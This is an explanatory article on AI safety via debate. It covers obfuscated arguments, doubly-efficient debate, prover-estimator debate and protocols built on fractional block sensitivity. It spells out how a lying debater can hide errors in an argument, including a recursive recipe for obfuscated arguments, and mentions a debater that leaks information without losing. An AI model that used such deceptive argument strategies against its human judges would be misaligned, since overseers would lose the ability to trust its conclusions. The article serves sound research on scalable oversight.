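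In theory, cross-examination also lets debaters with unlimited computing power settle every problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. The original game reaches only PSPACE, because everything in dispute has to fit into a transcript the judge can read. With cross-examination, a debater can refer to something far too large to describe, and the opponent can question copies of that debater about any part of it.

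But the rule may make training less stable. A liar would want to give answers that its own saved copies would also give, but that the opponent, a copy of the same model, can't predict. Barnes and colleagues suspected that a game with these incentives has no equilibrium. That would be a problem for Irving and colleagues' hope that training settles into an honest equilibrium.

### True claims in a misleading framework

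Some dishonest debaters broke a problem down in the wrong way and then made only true claims about the parts. An honest debater who spent the debate attacking this framework never got to present a better one, so Barnes and colleagues had both sides build their own argument in every round as well as attack the other's. Barnes and Christiano later added a question to every round about which answer is better overall, which let the honest debater dispute the framework itself.

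Judges also began comparing two answers to the same question instead of ruling on whether claims were true. Some claims are hard to call true or false, such as "The king of France is bald", since France has no king. Comparing answers also lets an honest debater say that something is probably true and beat an overconfident opponent.

### When the honest debater can't find the error

All of these rules help an honest debater who knows where the flaw is. Barnes found a case where she didn't know, while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She was confident that, without friction, both must squirt equally far, because otherwise a perpetual motion machine would be possible. But Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, seemed to imply that the pressure was higher in one pipe, so its water should go farther. She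 was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but couldn't say which step was at fault.

An honest debater could hope that the judge would find the perpetual motion argument more convincing. But the judge would then have to compare two large arguments, when debate was meant to reduce the dispute to one small claim.

Over the following year, Barnes and Christiano came to think that liars could create this situation deliberately. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false and that a few of the steps must be wrong, but neither knows which. Irving and others had already pointed out that the best strategy in a debate might take too much computation to find, as RSA-2048 shows. Barnes and Christiano added that a person arguing in ordinary language can often bring this about, and that the result looks much like honest argument. As far as they could tell, a liar could do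 this for every physics question they had been studying.

They describe a general recipe for lying. The liar picks a claim related to the question that would probably be true if the liar's answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it. The liar argues that the claim is true and that the answer follows from it, then uses the same recipe to defend each of those two statements. After many repetitions, the liar has probably relied on several false claims without knowing which ones are false.

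Formal logic gives an exact version. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a claim A that has a 50% chance of being true as far as either debater knows, and asserts two things:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if A is false, Alice's first statement is false and her second is true. If A is true, the reverse holds. Either way, exactly one of her statements is false, and Bob doesn't know which.

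Alice can defend each statement with two more, using a new claim that is equally uncertain. There are now four statements, and only one is false. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024. Bob has known from the start that F is false, but that doesn't help him choose which half to pursue in each round, so he has a one in 1,024 chance of reaching the false statement.

### Twenty checks in a thousand steps

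Suppose a false argument has 1,000 steps, five of which are wrong, and neither debater knows which. A debate that follows one random path to a single step finds an error 0.5% of the time. If the judge checks 20 steps at random, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 600 checks, or about 450 if the judge never checks the same step twice.

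If the chance of finding the flaw is 9.5%, the rough model from the first section gives an advantage of only about 0.06 for telling the truth.

An honest argument of the same length has 1,000 correct steps, but a dishonest opponent can still claim that it contains an error too hard to find, as Alice did with Bob's primality proof. In both cases, one debater says the argument is probably sound and the other says it probably contains an error somewhere.

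Checking 20 steps barely helps a judge tell an honest argument from one with five errors. All 20 will be correct if the argument is honest, but they will also all be correct about 90% of the time if it has five errors. A judge who began with even odds and found no errors in those steps should be only 52.5% confident that the argument is sound.

### What the judge can still trust

Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if random checking would probably expose an error in it. The argument could be small enough, say 20 steps, for the judge to check every step. It could also be robust, meaning that its conclusion is right unless many steps are wrong. If a 1,000-step argument needed at least 200 bad steps to reach a false conclusion, 20 random checks would find a bad step 98.8% of the time.

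They had hoped that examining a few well-chosen parts of an argument could show that the whole was sound, even if the argument was far too long to write out. They now called this "overly optimistic". Debate might still verify arguments too large for people to check unaided, but those arguments would have to be small compared with the computation used in training. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that small or that robust.

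They also state the conclusion in terms of complexity classes, saying that if the debaters can compute only in polynomial time, judges can trust conclusions in MA but not everything in PSPACE. MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin has unlimited computing power and writes out a complete proof. Arthur checks it in polynomial time, and may make random choices and accept a small chance of error. Every problem in MA is also in PSPACE, but theorists expect MA to be much smaller.

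Arthur's proof has to be short enough to write out in full, whereas in the original theory of debate the full argument can be exponentially long, because the opponent knows which tiny part to examine. If Bob doesn't know, he can only pick a part at random, and Arthur could do that without him. Barnes told Filan that this is fairly clear when every step of an argument has to be correct. For arguments with several alternative routes to a conclusion, she wasn't sure the team had the theory right.

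One reader suggested an alternative in which each debater writes out a full argument in terms the judge understands, and the opponent can then quote any unsupported passage. Barnes replied that this works and was close to how she expected people to run debates in practice. But it covers only arguments short enough to write down, so it can't handle problems beyond MA.

### Can judges learn to recognise these arguments?

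Judges could reject obfuscated arguments if they had some distinctive feature. Barnes and Christiano considered two candidates. One is that a liar's argument doesn't reflect how anybody came to believe its conclusion. But an honest debater's argument may not either, because the debater may have reached the answer through intuition and shortcuts, and then had to build a longer argument for a judge who doesn't share them.

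The other is that obfuscated arguments are long and fail if any one of many steps is wrong. Honest arguments about the physics questions were often like this too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of two of them, and each already had about 30 claims. On claims simple enough to judge, the two sides' probabilities were at most about as far apart as 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

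A debater could also tell the judge that the opponent's argument looks obfuscated. Barnes called this the obvious next step, but an expert's suspicion may rest on experience that is hard to put into an argument.

A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* is more hopeful, arguing that to hide an error, a liar has to spread a small chance of error over many parts of an argument without contracting the rest of it. This is easy with prime factors, but it may be hard for most questions, and researchers may be able to identify the exceptions in advance. A respondent agrees that factoring is unusual, because a search for a factor has no partial success. When the task is to find the best option, more work usually turns up a better one, so the judge could give each side extra computing time in turn and see whether the answer changes.

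The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* proposes letting a debate end undecided if neither side makes a clear case. This would keep judges from endorsing an obfuscated argument, but a liar could then block a true answer by making the debate confusing enough. Barnes told Filan that she worried about forced draws as much as about dishonest wins, since a method that always ends in a draw is useless.

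### How strong the evidence is

In the same 2021 interview, Barnes said the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that people can produce obfuscated arguments whenever they like. The team had written some, looked them over and found them convincing enough to move on to other work. She called the result "really not very solid" and wanted somebody to test whether people can tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. The team also had not systematically asked other experts to look for the errors. The honest debaters may also have argued badly. If they had relied on several independent lines of evidence, one doubtful step would have weakened their case less.

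Even so, Barnes thought the problem made debate significantly less powerful than the team had hoped. She added that an experiment in which people failed to produce such arguments would not be very reassuring. People don't normally argue this way, but a model trained long enough to win debates might become very good at it.

Theorists have taken the problem seriously despite the thin evidence. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still describes it as a major obstacle for earlier work on provably correct debate rules, and says a later protocol avoids it only for questions that break down into sufficiently stable parts.

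## Proofs that an honest debater need not outwork a liar

Obfuscated arguments work because finding the error takes more computing power than the honest debater has. Irving and colleagues' 2018 theorem ignored this limit because it assumed both debaters had unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues looked for rules under which an honest debater with limited computing power still wins.

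When Brown-Cohen and colleagues presented the work at the ICML machine learning conference, their slides listed four challenges for the earlier theory. Three were that human judgement is noisy, that it is expensive, and that real debaters don't have unlimited computing power. The other was the 2018 claim: "It should be harder to lie, than to refute a lie." They took this to mean that the honest strategy should defeat every dishonest one, even one with unlimited computing power. This turned a conjecture about how debates tend to go into a requirement that a given set of rules either meets or fails.

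### A cost for each player

Suppose that a fixed procedure answers a question in *T* steps. Each step is either mechanical, such as adding two numbers, or a small yes-or-no question that needs human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a debate doubly efficient if it meets these conditions:

- The honest debater can win with a modest amount of computing. In their main protocols, this is only slightly more than the procedure itself takes.
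- The judge accepts a true claim more than half the time and a false one less than half the time, whatever the dishonest debater does.
- The judge does far less work than the debaters and puts few questions to people, ideally a number that stays the same however large *T* is.

"Doubly" refers to the honest debater and the judge. The definition sets no limit on how much the liar can compute.

The theory represents people by a human-judgement oracle, a black box that answers a small question as a human judge would. Debaters can consult it as often as they like, because their queries represent a model predicting what people would say. The judge's queries represent asking real people, and only these count as human effort.

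### One bad clause in ten thousand

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but gained enormous power in New York by drafting laws. A few key phrases were enough, and the legislators who passed the laws didn't realise how much power they were giving him. If an AI system drafted laws, expert lawyers would have to read every line of every training example to be sure that it hadn't done the same.

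Imagine a bill with 10,000 clauses. The procedure is to ask of each clause whether it gives an official powers that the bill's summary leaves out. Alice falsely claims that no clause does. When people would all give the same answer to each question, the debate has three steps:

1. Alice writes out a complete record of the procedure, including the answer she predicts a person would give about each clause.
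2. Bob names one entry that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that entry against the earlier entries it depends on, asking a person if necessary. Bob wins if the entry is wrong, and Alice wins if it is right.

Alice's record must contain a wrong entry, because a record with every step right would end in the true answer. Bob can find the wrong entry by carrying out the procedure himself. If the wrong entry is for clause 4,127, a person has to read only that clause, not the other 9,999.

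If Alice's claim is true, she can write a correct record, and any entry Bob names will pass the check. He can't just say there must be a mistake somewhere, as Alice did about Bob's primality proof. The rules therefore deal with spurious objections as well as lies.

Each honest debater needs time proportional to *T* log *T*. The logarithm comes from keeping track of a position in the record. The judge asks people at most one question, and the judge's own time is proportional to *l* log *T*, where *l* is the length of such a question.

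The slides also describe a simpler version that uses repeated halving, as in the 2018 argument about long simulations. The judge has to look at each halfway state Alice gives, so the judge has more work when the procedure uses a lot of memory. A full record avoids this, provided the judge can look up the disputed entry without reading the rest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues include that ability in their definition of cross-examination.

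After training, the two models would still debate, but without a human judge. Users would trust Alice's answer unless Bob pointed out a flaw. In Irving and colleagues' proposal, users could skip the debate.

### A cheap lie can still lose

The theorem shows that no amount of work will let a liar beat an opponent who does roughly the work of answering the question honestly. It doesn't show that a lie takes more work to tell than to refute. Alice lied about the bill with very little effort, by writing "no" 10,000 times, while Bob had to work out how a person would answer 10,000 questions.

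This is weaker in one way than the first section's condition, which is that an opponent can find the flaw with about as much work as the lie took. But it may be enough for training, which rewards debaters for winning, not for saving effort. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the result as a guarantee that it is "easier to tell the truth than to lie", which is accurate if lying means lying successfully.

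Alice can't hide an error from Bob here because they agreed on the procedure in advance and he can evaluate every step. The debate about whether RSA-2048 is prime shows why both conditions matter. If they agreed on a primality test, Alice has to write out the test instead of making claims about ranges of factors, and Bob can find her mistake by running it. If they agreed to try every possible factor up to the square root, neither debater can write the record, which has about 10³⁰⁸ entries.

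### When people disagree about a step

People often give different answers to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this by treating each human answer as random, as if the judge asked a randomly chosen person.

Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to search for studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. Some people will see a clear flaw where others see a minor one, so Alice can't write down a single correct answer for each study. The debaters follow these rules at each step:

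1. Alice states the probability that a person would say yes. For one study, she says that there is a 75% chance that a person would see a clear flaw.
2. Each debater asks a fresh copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.3.
3. Alice records a yes if the result is no higher than her probability. Since 0.3 is below 0.75, she records a flaw and leaves the study out.
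4. Bob either lets the debate continue or stops it to object to her probability.

If Bob objects, the judge asks many people the question and compares the share who say yes with Alice's 75%. If the two are close enough, Alice wins. Otherwise, Bob wins. If Bob never objects, the last entry in the record decides the debate.

Adding the two numbers stops either debater from choosing the noise. If one number is truly random, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the other number is. The copies answer separately, so neither can adjust its number to suit the other's.

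So Alice can no longer make the simulated share price rise every day. She has to state a 50% chance of a rise each day, and the shared number determines whether the price rises. If she states 99% instead, Bob objects and the judge samples the step.

In the proof, the judge upholds an objection to a clearly inaccurate probability at least 98% of the time and upholds an objection to an accurate one at most 2% of the time. So in the rough model from the first section, *j* is at least 0.98 and *s* is at most 0.02. An honest Bob almost never misses a large error, so *f* is close to 1.

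Even so, the theorem guarantees the honest debater only a 60% chance of winning, because it covers procedures that may themselves be right only slightly more than two-thirds of the time. Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority verdict would raise the chance to about 99%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

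### Small errors that add up

The judge has to tolerate small errors in Alice's probabilities, because no poll is exact. Over a long procedure, these errors could add up to a wrong answer. The theorem therefore applies only if small errors in the probabilities barely change the final result.

A number *K* measures this sensitivity. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most a small amount, the probability of the final answer changes by less than *K* times that amount. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare averaging many people's answers with asking whether the number of yes answers is odd. If each of 1,000 recorded answers has a 1% chance of being wrong, the average shifts by at most one percentage point. But the recorded number of yes answers is about equally likely to be odd whether the true number is odd or even, so the judge learns almost nothing from it about which is the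 case. They argue that asking such a question is hardly meaningful when the answers are uncertain.

The table shows how the costs grow, leaving out constant factors. *S* is the amount of memory the procedure uses.

| Rules | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions put to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated halving, people agree | *T* log *T* | *S* log *T* | Constant |
| Full record, people agree | *T* log *T* | *l* log *T* | Constant |
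| Stated probabilities, people may disagree | *K*²*T* log *T* | *K*² + *l* log *T* | *K*² |

The number of human answers grows with the square of *K*, so the rules save effort only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*. For a million-step procedure with *K* at 1,000, *K*² is a million, so the rules save the judge no effort over checking every step.

The constant factors also matter. Even with *K* at 1, the formulas in the 2023 paper require Alice's probability to be within 1/600 of the poll, and settling one objection takes about 20 million human answers. For a million-step procedure, an honest debater would simulate about 80 million answers at every step. The Lean version uses different constants, and a model might estimate the probabilities directly instead of simulating people. A looser tolerance would also reduce the work, since estimating a share to within five percentage points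 takes only several hundred answers. But it would allow larger errors, and Holland and colleagues' debater uses this tolerance to leak information without losing.

### Arguments too long to write out

Both versions require the debaters to be able to produce a complete record that a person could check step by step. *T* is the length of that record, which may be much longer than the reasoning the AI system used.

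*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a reply to this worry. Under a common assumption in computer science, any computation an AI system can do can be broken into steps that a person could check, with at most a polynomial increase in length. But that increase can still be large enough to make the theorem useless in practice. If it squares the number of steps, a million-step computation becomes a record of a trillion steps. A model might also have learned a quick rule from its training data that it could justify to a person only by going through most of those data, like Alice with her million photographs of moles.

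Alice could try to save work by writing out in full only the step that Bob disputes. But Bob would have to know which step to dispute, which brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments. The conference slides list obfuscated arguments as future work, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* notes that doubly-efficient debate covers a narrower class of problems than the original theory.

The rules also work when Alice supplies a solution for the procedure to check. In the caffeine example, she could devise the research plan herself and justify each part, and the procedure would then check her justification and carry out the plan. This extends the result to MA (with human judgement allowed in the checking), which is as far as Barnes and Christiano thought judges could trust debate. Within that limit, the theorem means humans need to check only a few disputed points rather than the whole argument.

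The stated amount of work doesn't include finding the solution, because the theorem assumes the honest debater already has it. This favours Bob, who only has to check whatever solution Alice presents. An honest Alice who knows a solution exists but can't find it has nothing to present.

The theory also treats whatever answers people would give as correct. It allows for disagreement between people but not for a mistake that most of them share. If most raters misread a certain kind of legal clause, an honest Bob who objects to the misreading will lose. The slides list this as another open problem.

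### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* gives bounds on how much the judge reads, using a measure that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call debate query complexity. For a yes-or-no question, this is the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to reach the right verdict whenever the honest side plays perfectly. The debate itself can be any length.

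Their bound of log *s* + 3 bits for a circuit of *s* logic gates comes from almost the same rules as the bill debate. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log *s* bits, then its output and two inputs, which take three more.

With 1,024 gates, that is 13 bits. Suppose Bob names gate 700, which should output 1 only if both inputs are 1. If Alice wrote that its inputs are 1 and 0 and its output is 1, she loses.

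If the answer can depend on any of the question's *n* bits, the judge must read at least log *n* bits. Each bit the judge reads can determine where to look next, so a judge who reads *q* bits can look in fewer than 2^*q* places across all possible debates. If *q* were less than log *n*, the judge would never look at some bit that could change the answer. Letting the judge choose where to look at random lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

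The main theorem covers far more than circuits. A judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log *n* can decide exactly the questions in PSPACE/poly. This class consists of the problems in PSPACE and any that become solvable with a limited amount of advice that depends only on the question's length.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the judge needs to read only around 20 bits for a million-bit question, however complex it is. But 20 is log *n*, where *n* is the length of the question in bits, and that is the least the judge could need if the answer depends on every bit. If answering the question takes a circuit of *n*² gates, their bound is 43 bits. Both numbers are tiny compared with the length of the debate.

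These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so they limit the work of checking a flaw but not of finding one. The assumption matters little for a circuit of manageable size, because each debater only has to compute the output of every gate. But for the hardest problems in PSPACE, Bob may face a computation that no real system could finish. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge could still read so little if the debaters had limited computing power, or if the judge also had to consult people about values.

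### What the opponent adds, and whether training can find the strategy

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful, and that the truthfulness requirement depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. They propose having one AI system prove its answer to the judge without an opponent.

Older theorems about such proofs require an exact mathematical description of the task, which nobody has for human judgement. Chen and colleagues avoid this requirement for procedures whose result stays the same if a small share of the human answers change. The judge can then rely on random checks, as with Barnes and Christiano's robust arguments. If the result stays the same when 1% of the answers change, 300 checks have a 95% chance of catching a lie. Further checks confirm that the system combined the answers correctly.

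But one clause can change the verdict on the 10,000-clause bill, and a judge who checked 300 clauses at random would have a 3% chance of finding it. As Chen and colleagues explain, when a result depends on every answer being right, a judge facing a single AI system would have to check them all. The judge doesn't have to do this if an opponent can find the bad clause.

Neither the 2018 theorem nor doubly-efficient debate shows that training will produce such an opponent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a winning honest strategy exists and that a debater has enough compute to carry it out. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a model might still never find it. In their version, the debaters start without knowing the judge's standards. They learn only from verdicts and are never told the true answers.

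Lechner and colleagues prove that on some problems, debaters who compete can't learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate to get useful verdicts can learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. They also describe problems on which a learner needs to make only *d* mistakes if all the judge's verdicts are right, but must make a number proportional to *d* times *k* if *k* verdicts are wrong. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, *k* wrong labels cause only about *k* extra mistakes when *k* is large. They built these problems to show the worst case, and they don't estimate how often real debates would resemble them.

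## Proofs for arguments that survive small errors

Doubly-efficient debate works only if the debaters can write out their whole argument. If the argument is too long, they have to keep breaking a claim into sub-claims until they reach one that a person can judge. A liar can then use an obfuscated argument, which contains an error that neither debater can find.

Two newer sets of rules for such debates rely on a narrower version of Irving and colleagues' claim, in which refuting a lie is easy if the conclusion doesn't depend on any small group of sub-claims. A false conclusion then needs many false sub-claims to support it, and an opponent can win without knowing which sub-claims are false.

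### An opponent who only states probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the opponent's job. Alice, the prover, argues for an answer. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each of her statements is to be true. The debate has six steps:

1. Alice makes a claim, and Bob states the probability that it is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into sub-claims.
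3. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim, which can depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
4. The judge checks whether these probabilities fit the one Bob gave for the whole claim. Alice gains if they differ in the direction she predicted and loses if they differ in the other direction.
5. Alice picks a sub-claim on which she thinks Bob is wrong, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for that sub-claim.
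6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from that verdict.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. Alice also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger on average when Bob thinks her claim is more probable.

In earlier debates of this kind, Bob chose which sub-claim to dispute, so he had to know where the error was. In the newer version, Alice has to find an error in Bob's probabilities, and Bob wins if neither of them can locate a flaw.

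*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares an obfuscated argument to a software change that puts all the logic into one giant function. Such a change is probably full of bugs, but even the programmer may not know where. Suppose Alice claims that a program works and makes one sub-claim for each of its ten parts. Exactly one part has a bug, and neither debater can find it. Under the old rules, Bob would have a one in ten chance of picking the faulty part. Under the new rules, he gives each part a 90% chance of working and adds that exactly one is broken, so the program as a whole has no chance of working.

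Alice can bet that 90% is too low for one of the parts. She gains 0.1, the gap between 90% and certainty, if that part works, and loses 0.9 if it is the broken one. She will pick a working part nine times in ten, so on average she gains 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Betting that 90% is too high also earns her nothing on average. She could profit only by knowing more than Bob about where the bug is.

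### Whether Bob can find the right probabilities

Most arguments are more complicated than ten parts with one bug. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy Alice uses, Bob can give probabilities that she can't distinguish from the truth on average. They construct Bob's probabilities by first treating every combination of answers as equally likely. They then look for a bet that Alice would win on average, adjust the probabilities to remove her advantage, and repeat. The number of adjustments is limited, so Bob's finished strategy takes only moderately more computing than Alice's.

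Nobody can run this procedure, because each adjustment requires the true answers. It proves that a good strategy for Bob exists, but training would have to find one by other means. Bob's computation also grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims per round. The bound contains a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* sub-claims, which is about a billion when *q* is 10.

The proof also assumes that Bob knows as much as Alice. When a commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied that the two debaters should be the same model or similar ones. If Alice were a stronger model, Irving expected her to find arguments that Bob couldn't answer.

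### Why an honest prover needs a stable argument

Bob can also be the liar. Suppose Alice makes a true claim that depends on 100 sub-claims all being true. Bob says that exactly one of them is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This completely contradicts her claim, but his probability for each sub-claim is wrong by only one percentage point. Alice knows he is lying but gains very little by disputing any one of his estimates.

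Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if an error of at most ε in Bob's probability for each sub-claim leads to an error of at most ρ × ε in his probability for the main claim. The argument with 100 essential sub-claims has a ρ of 100. If the conclusion fails only if at least a quarter of the supporting sub-claims are false, ρ is 4.

The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, which makes it unprofitable for Bob to lie about a stable argument. Suppose ρ is 4, the debaters split the claim three times, and Bob gives Alice's true claim a probability of zero. This saves him from losing 1/256 of a point at the start. The table shows how wrong he must be in each round to keep the lie going, and how much he loses if he starts telling the truth.

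| Round | Stake | Bob's error on the claim in dispute | Cost of telling the truth now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/64 | 1 | 1/64 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| Final judgement | 1 | 1/64 | 1/64 |

To defend a false probability, Bob has to be at least a quarter as wrong about one of the sub-claims, and Alice picks the one on which he is most wrong. His error can shrink by at most a factor of four each round, but the stake grows by the same factor. If he hasn't already given up, the lie ends at the final judgement, so he loses at least 1/64 to avoid losing 1/256. If ρ were 100 and the stakes still grew by a factor of four, his error would shrink to one in a million by the end and he would gain by lying.

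The opening reward is also all an honest Alice earns from an honest Bob. In this example, training would have to detect a difference in reward of about 1/256 of a point between telling the truth and lying. More rounds or a higher ρ would make the difference even smaller.

The 2025 version of the paper used a stricter definition that required the error in the main claim to be smaller than the largest error in the sub-claims. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected a mistake in their main theorem and changed the definition to the one above, which lets errors grow by a fixed factor.

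### Useful for stable arguments, safe for the rest

According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, debate needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. An honest Bob can beat a false argument on average whether or not it is stable. Without stability, an honest Alice may be unable to win with a true answer. Her average payoff then falls below a known threshold, so developers can tell that training has failed. Buhl and colleagues describe this outcome as the debate returning no answer.

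These rules remove one of the four conditions in the first section, the need for an opponent to find the flaw. The drawback is that some true answers lose to vague doubts, much as they might to spurious objections.

Safety becomes less certain if Alice has to make an unstable argument stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how she can do this with a method John von Neumann devised for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. She replaces each question a person must answer with several independent pieces of evidence and accepts the answer most of them support. If three independent pieces of evidence each have a 90% chance of being right, the majority is right 97.2% of the time, but only 90% of the time if all three come from the same source and are right or wrong together.

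The rules of the debate include no check that evidence is independent, and asking the judge more questions about each piece can't establish it. Establishing independence requires knowing how the evidence came about. If the evidence is wrongly treated as independent, the debate may reward a false answer, so safety in this case does depend on the assumption of independence.

### Checking a few papers at random

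In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun, Lijie Chen and Jonah Brown-Cohen replaced Bob's probabilities with random checks. In their example, an AI agent has completed a social science research project and has to defend a statistical assumption. The debaters agree that the assumption is justified if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Each sub-claim is that one particular paper is correct and supports the assumption.

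At each level of the debate:

1. Alice lists the sub-claims and says which are true.
2. Bob calculates how easily a few wrong answers could reverse her conclusion. If it is too easy, by a limit set in advance, Alice loses at once.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities that he calculates from the structure of the argument. Alice then has to defend what she said about it by breaking it into further sub-claims.

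At the lowest level, a person answers the remaining question, and Alice wins if she gave the same answer.

Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers support the assumption. If she is lying about the majority, at most half of them do, so she has wrongly counted at least one-sixth of all the papers as support. If Bob picks at random from the papers she counted as support, he has at least a (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4 chance of picking a misreported one.

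Now suppose she says that 50 of 99 papers support it. One misreported paper would reverse the conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under these rules he can instead reject her argument as too sensitive. Li, Xun and colleagues consider this reasonable when every step relies on fuzzy human judgement, since people should distrust any such argument that fails if a single judgement is wrong.

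### Measuring how fragile an argument is

The limit in the second step is on fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of answers that would reverse the conclusion if all of them changed. If Alice says that six of nine papers support a claim that needs five, any two of the six form a sensitive block, because changing both would leave only four.

Let *f* be the rule that turns Alice's answers *z* into a conclusion. Give each sensitive block *B* a weight *w*(*B*) of zero or more, so that the blocks containing any one sub-claim have a combined weight of at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight possible:

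fbs(*f*, *z*) = max Σ *w*(*B*), where the sum of *w*(*B*) over all blocks containing sub-claim *i* is at most 1 for every *i*

The six supporting papers can form three separate pairs. Giving each pair a weight of 1 makes a total of 3, which is the maximum. The measure is "fractional" because a block's weight doesn't have to be a whole number.

Bob gets his probabilities by solving a related problem, in which he gives weights to the papers instead of the blocks. He uses as little total weight as he can while making sure the papers in every sensitive block have a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total equals the fractional block sensitivity. Here he gives each supporting paper a weight of 1/2, for a total of 3, and picks a paper with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, the answers she got wrong must form a sensitive block. That block has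 at least 1 of the total weight of 3, so Bob has at least a one in three chance of picking a wrong answer.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an argument is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity, measured at the true answers, is at most ρ.

### What three levels of checking cost

If Alice lies at the top of the debate, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance at each level of moving to another false answer. Over *d* levels, his chance of reaching a false answer that a person will reject is at least 1/ρ^*d*. The table compares three arguments, assuming every level has the same structure.

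| What Alice says | Fewest misreported papers if she is lying | Fractional block sensitivity | Its value cubed, for three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of the papers support the claim, which needs a majority | One-sixth of all papers | 4 | 64 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim, which needs a majority | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 papers support the claim, which needs all of them | 1 | 99 | 970,299 |

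With 99 sub-claims at every step, the full argument also has 99³ = 970,299 questions at its lowest level. Random checks are therefore no more efficient than checking everything if every sub-claim is essential. For the argument in the top row, one debate has at least a one in 64 chance of catching a lie, and about 190 debates together have a 95% chance. Each debate ends by asking a person one question.

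An honest Alice has to answer 99 sub-claims at each of three levels, or 297 in a debate. Under the doubly-efficient rules, the judge would need to ask a person only one question, but the debaters would have to work through all 970,299 questions.

In the rough model from the first section, *f* is only 1/64 for a single debate. An honest Alice never loses, so *s* is zero and any loss shows that she lied, provided people judge the final questions correctly. If they made random mistakes on 1% of those questions, an honest Alice would have about an 85% chance of losing at least one of 190 debates. Developers would then have to compare how often she lost, which would take many more debates.

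### What the 2026 rules improve

The 2025 guarantee holds on average over many questions. It shows that a well-trained Alice would answer most of them correctly, but not that the judge would favour the right side on any particular question. The guarantee from Li, Xun and colleagues covers every question.

Their rules also make honesty a dominant strategy, meaning each debater does best by being honest, whatever the other does. Under the 2025 rules, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, possibly in complicated ways, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend giving Bob several training updates for each one Alice gets, to let him keep adapting to her. Li, Xun and colleagues expect training for a dominant strategy to be much more stable.

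An honest Bob also needs much less ability under these rules, because random checks expose Alice's lies. He only has to understand how her conclusion depends on her sub-claims, and a computer program could do the rest. He doesn't have to know which papers she misreported, or anything about social science.

The judge may not need an opponent. Chen and colleagues showed that random checks can work with a single AI system if a small share of wrong answers can't change the result. Li, Xun and colleagues point out that any argument meeting this condition has low fractional block sensitivity. But Chen and colleagues' method requires a complete procedure fixed in advance, whereas an honest Alice can choose her sub-claims during the debate.

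### Why no other rules can do much better

Li, Xun and colleagues also prove a lower bound for the case where human judgement is a black box, meaning that the only way to learn how people would answer a question is to ask them. If each step of an argument with *d* levels has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, judging the argument correctly with probability 1 − ε takes at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^*d* questions. For example, if ρ is 4 and the argument has three levels, being right 95% of the time takes at least 58 questions.

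The bound holds even if Bob is honest, helps the judge and can see the whole argument. However he and the judge choose their questions, there is some sensitive block they are unlikely to ask about. If only the answers in that block were different, the conclusion would be reversed, but the debate would look the same until somebody asked for one of those answers. The proof assumes that the lowest-level questions are all different, because otherwise asking one could settle several.

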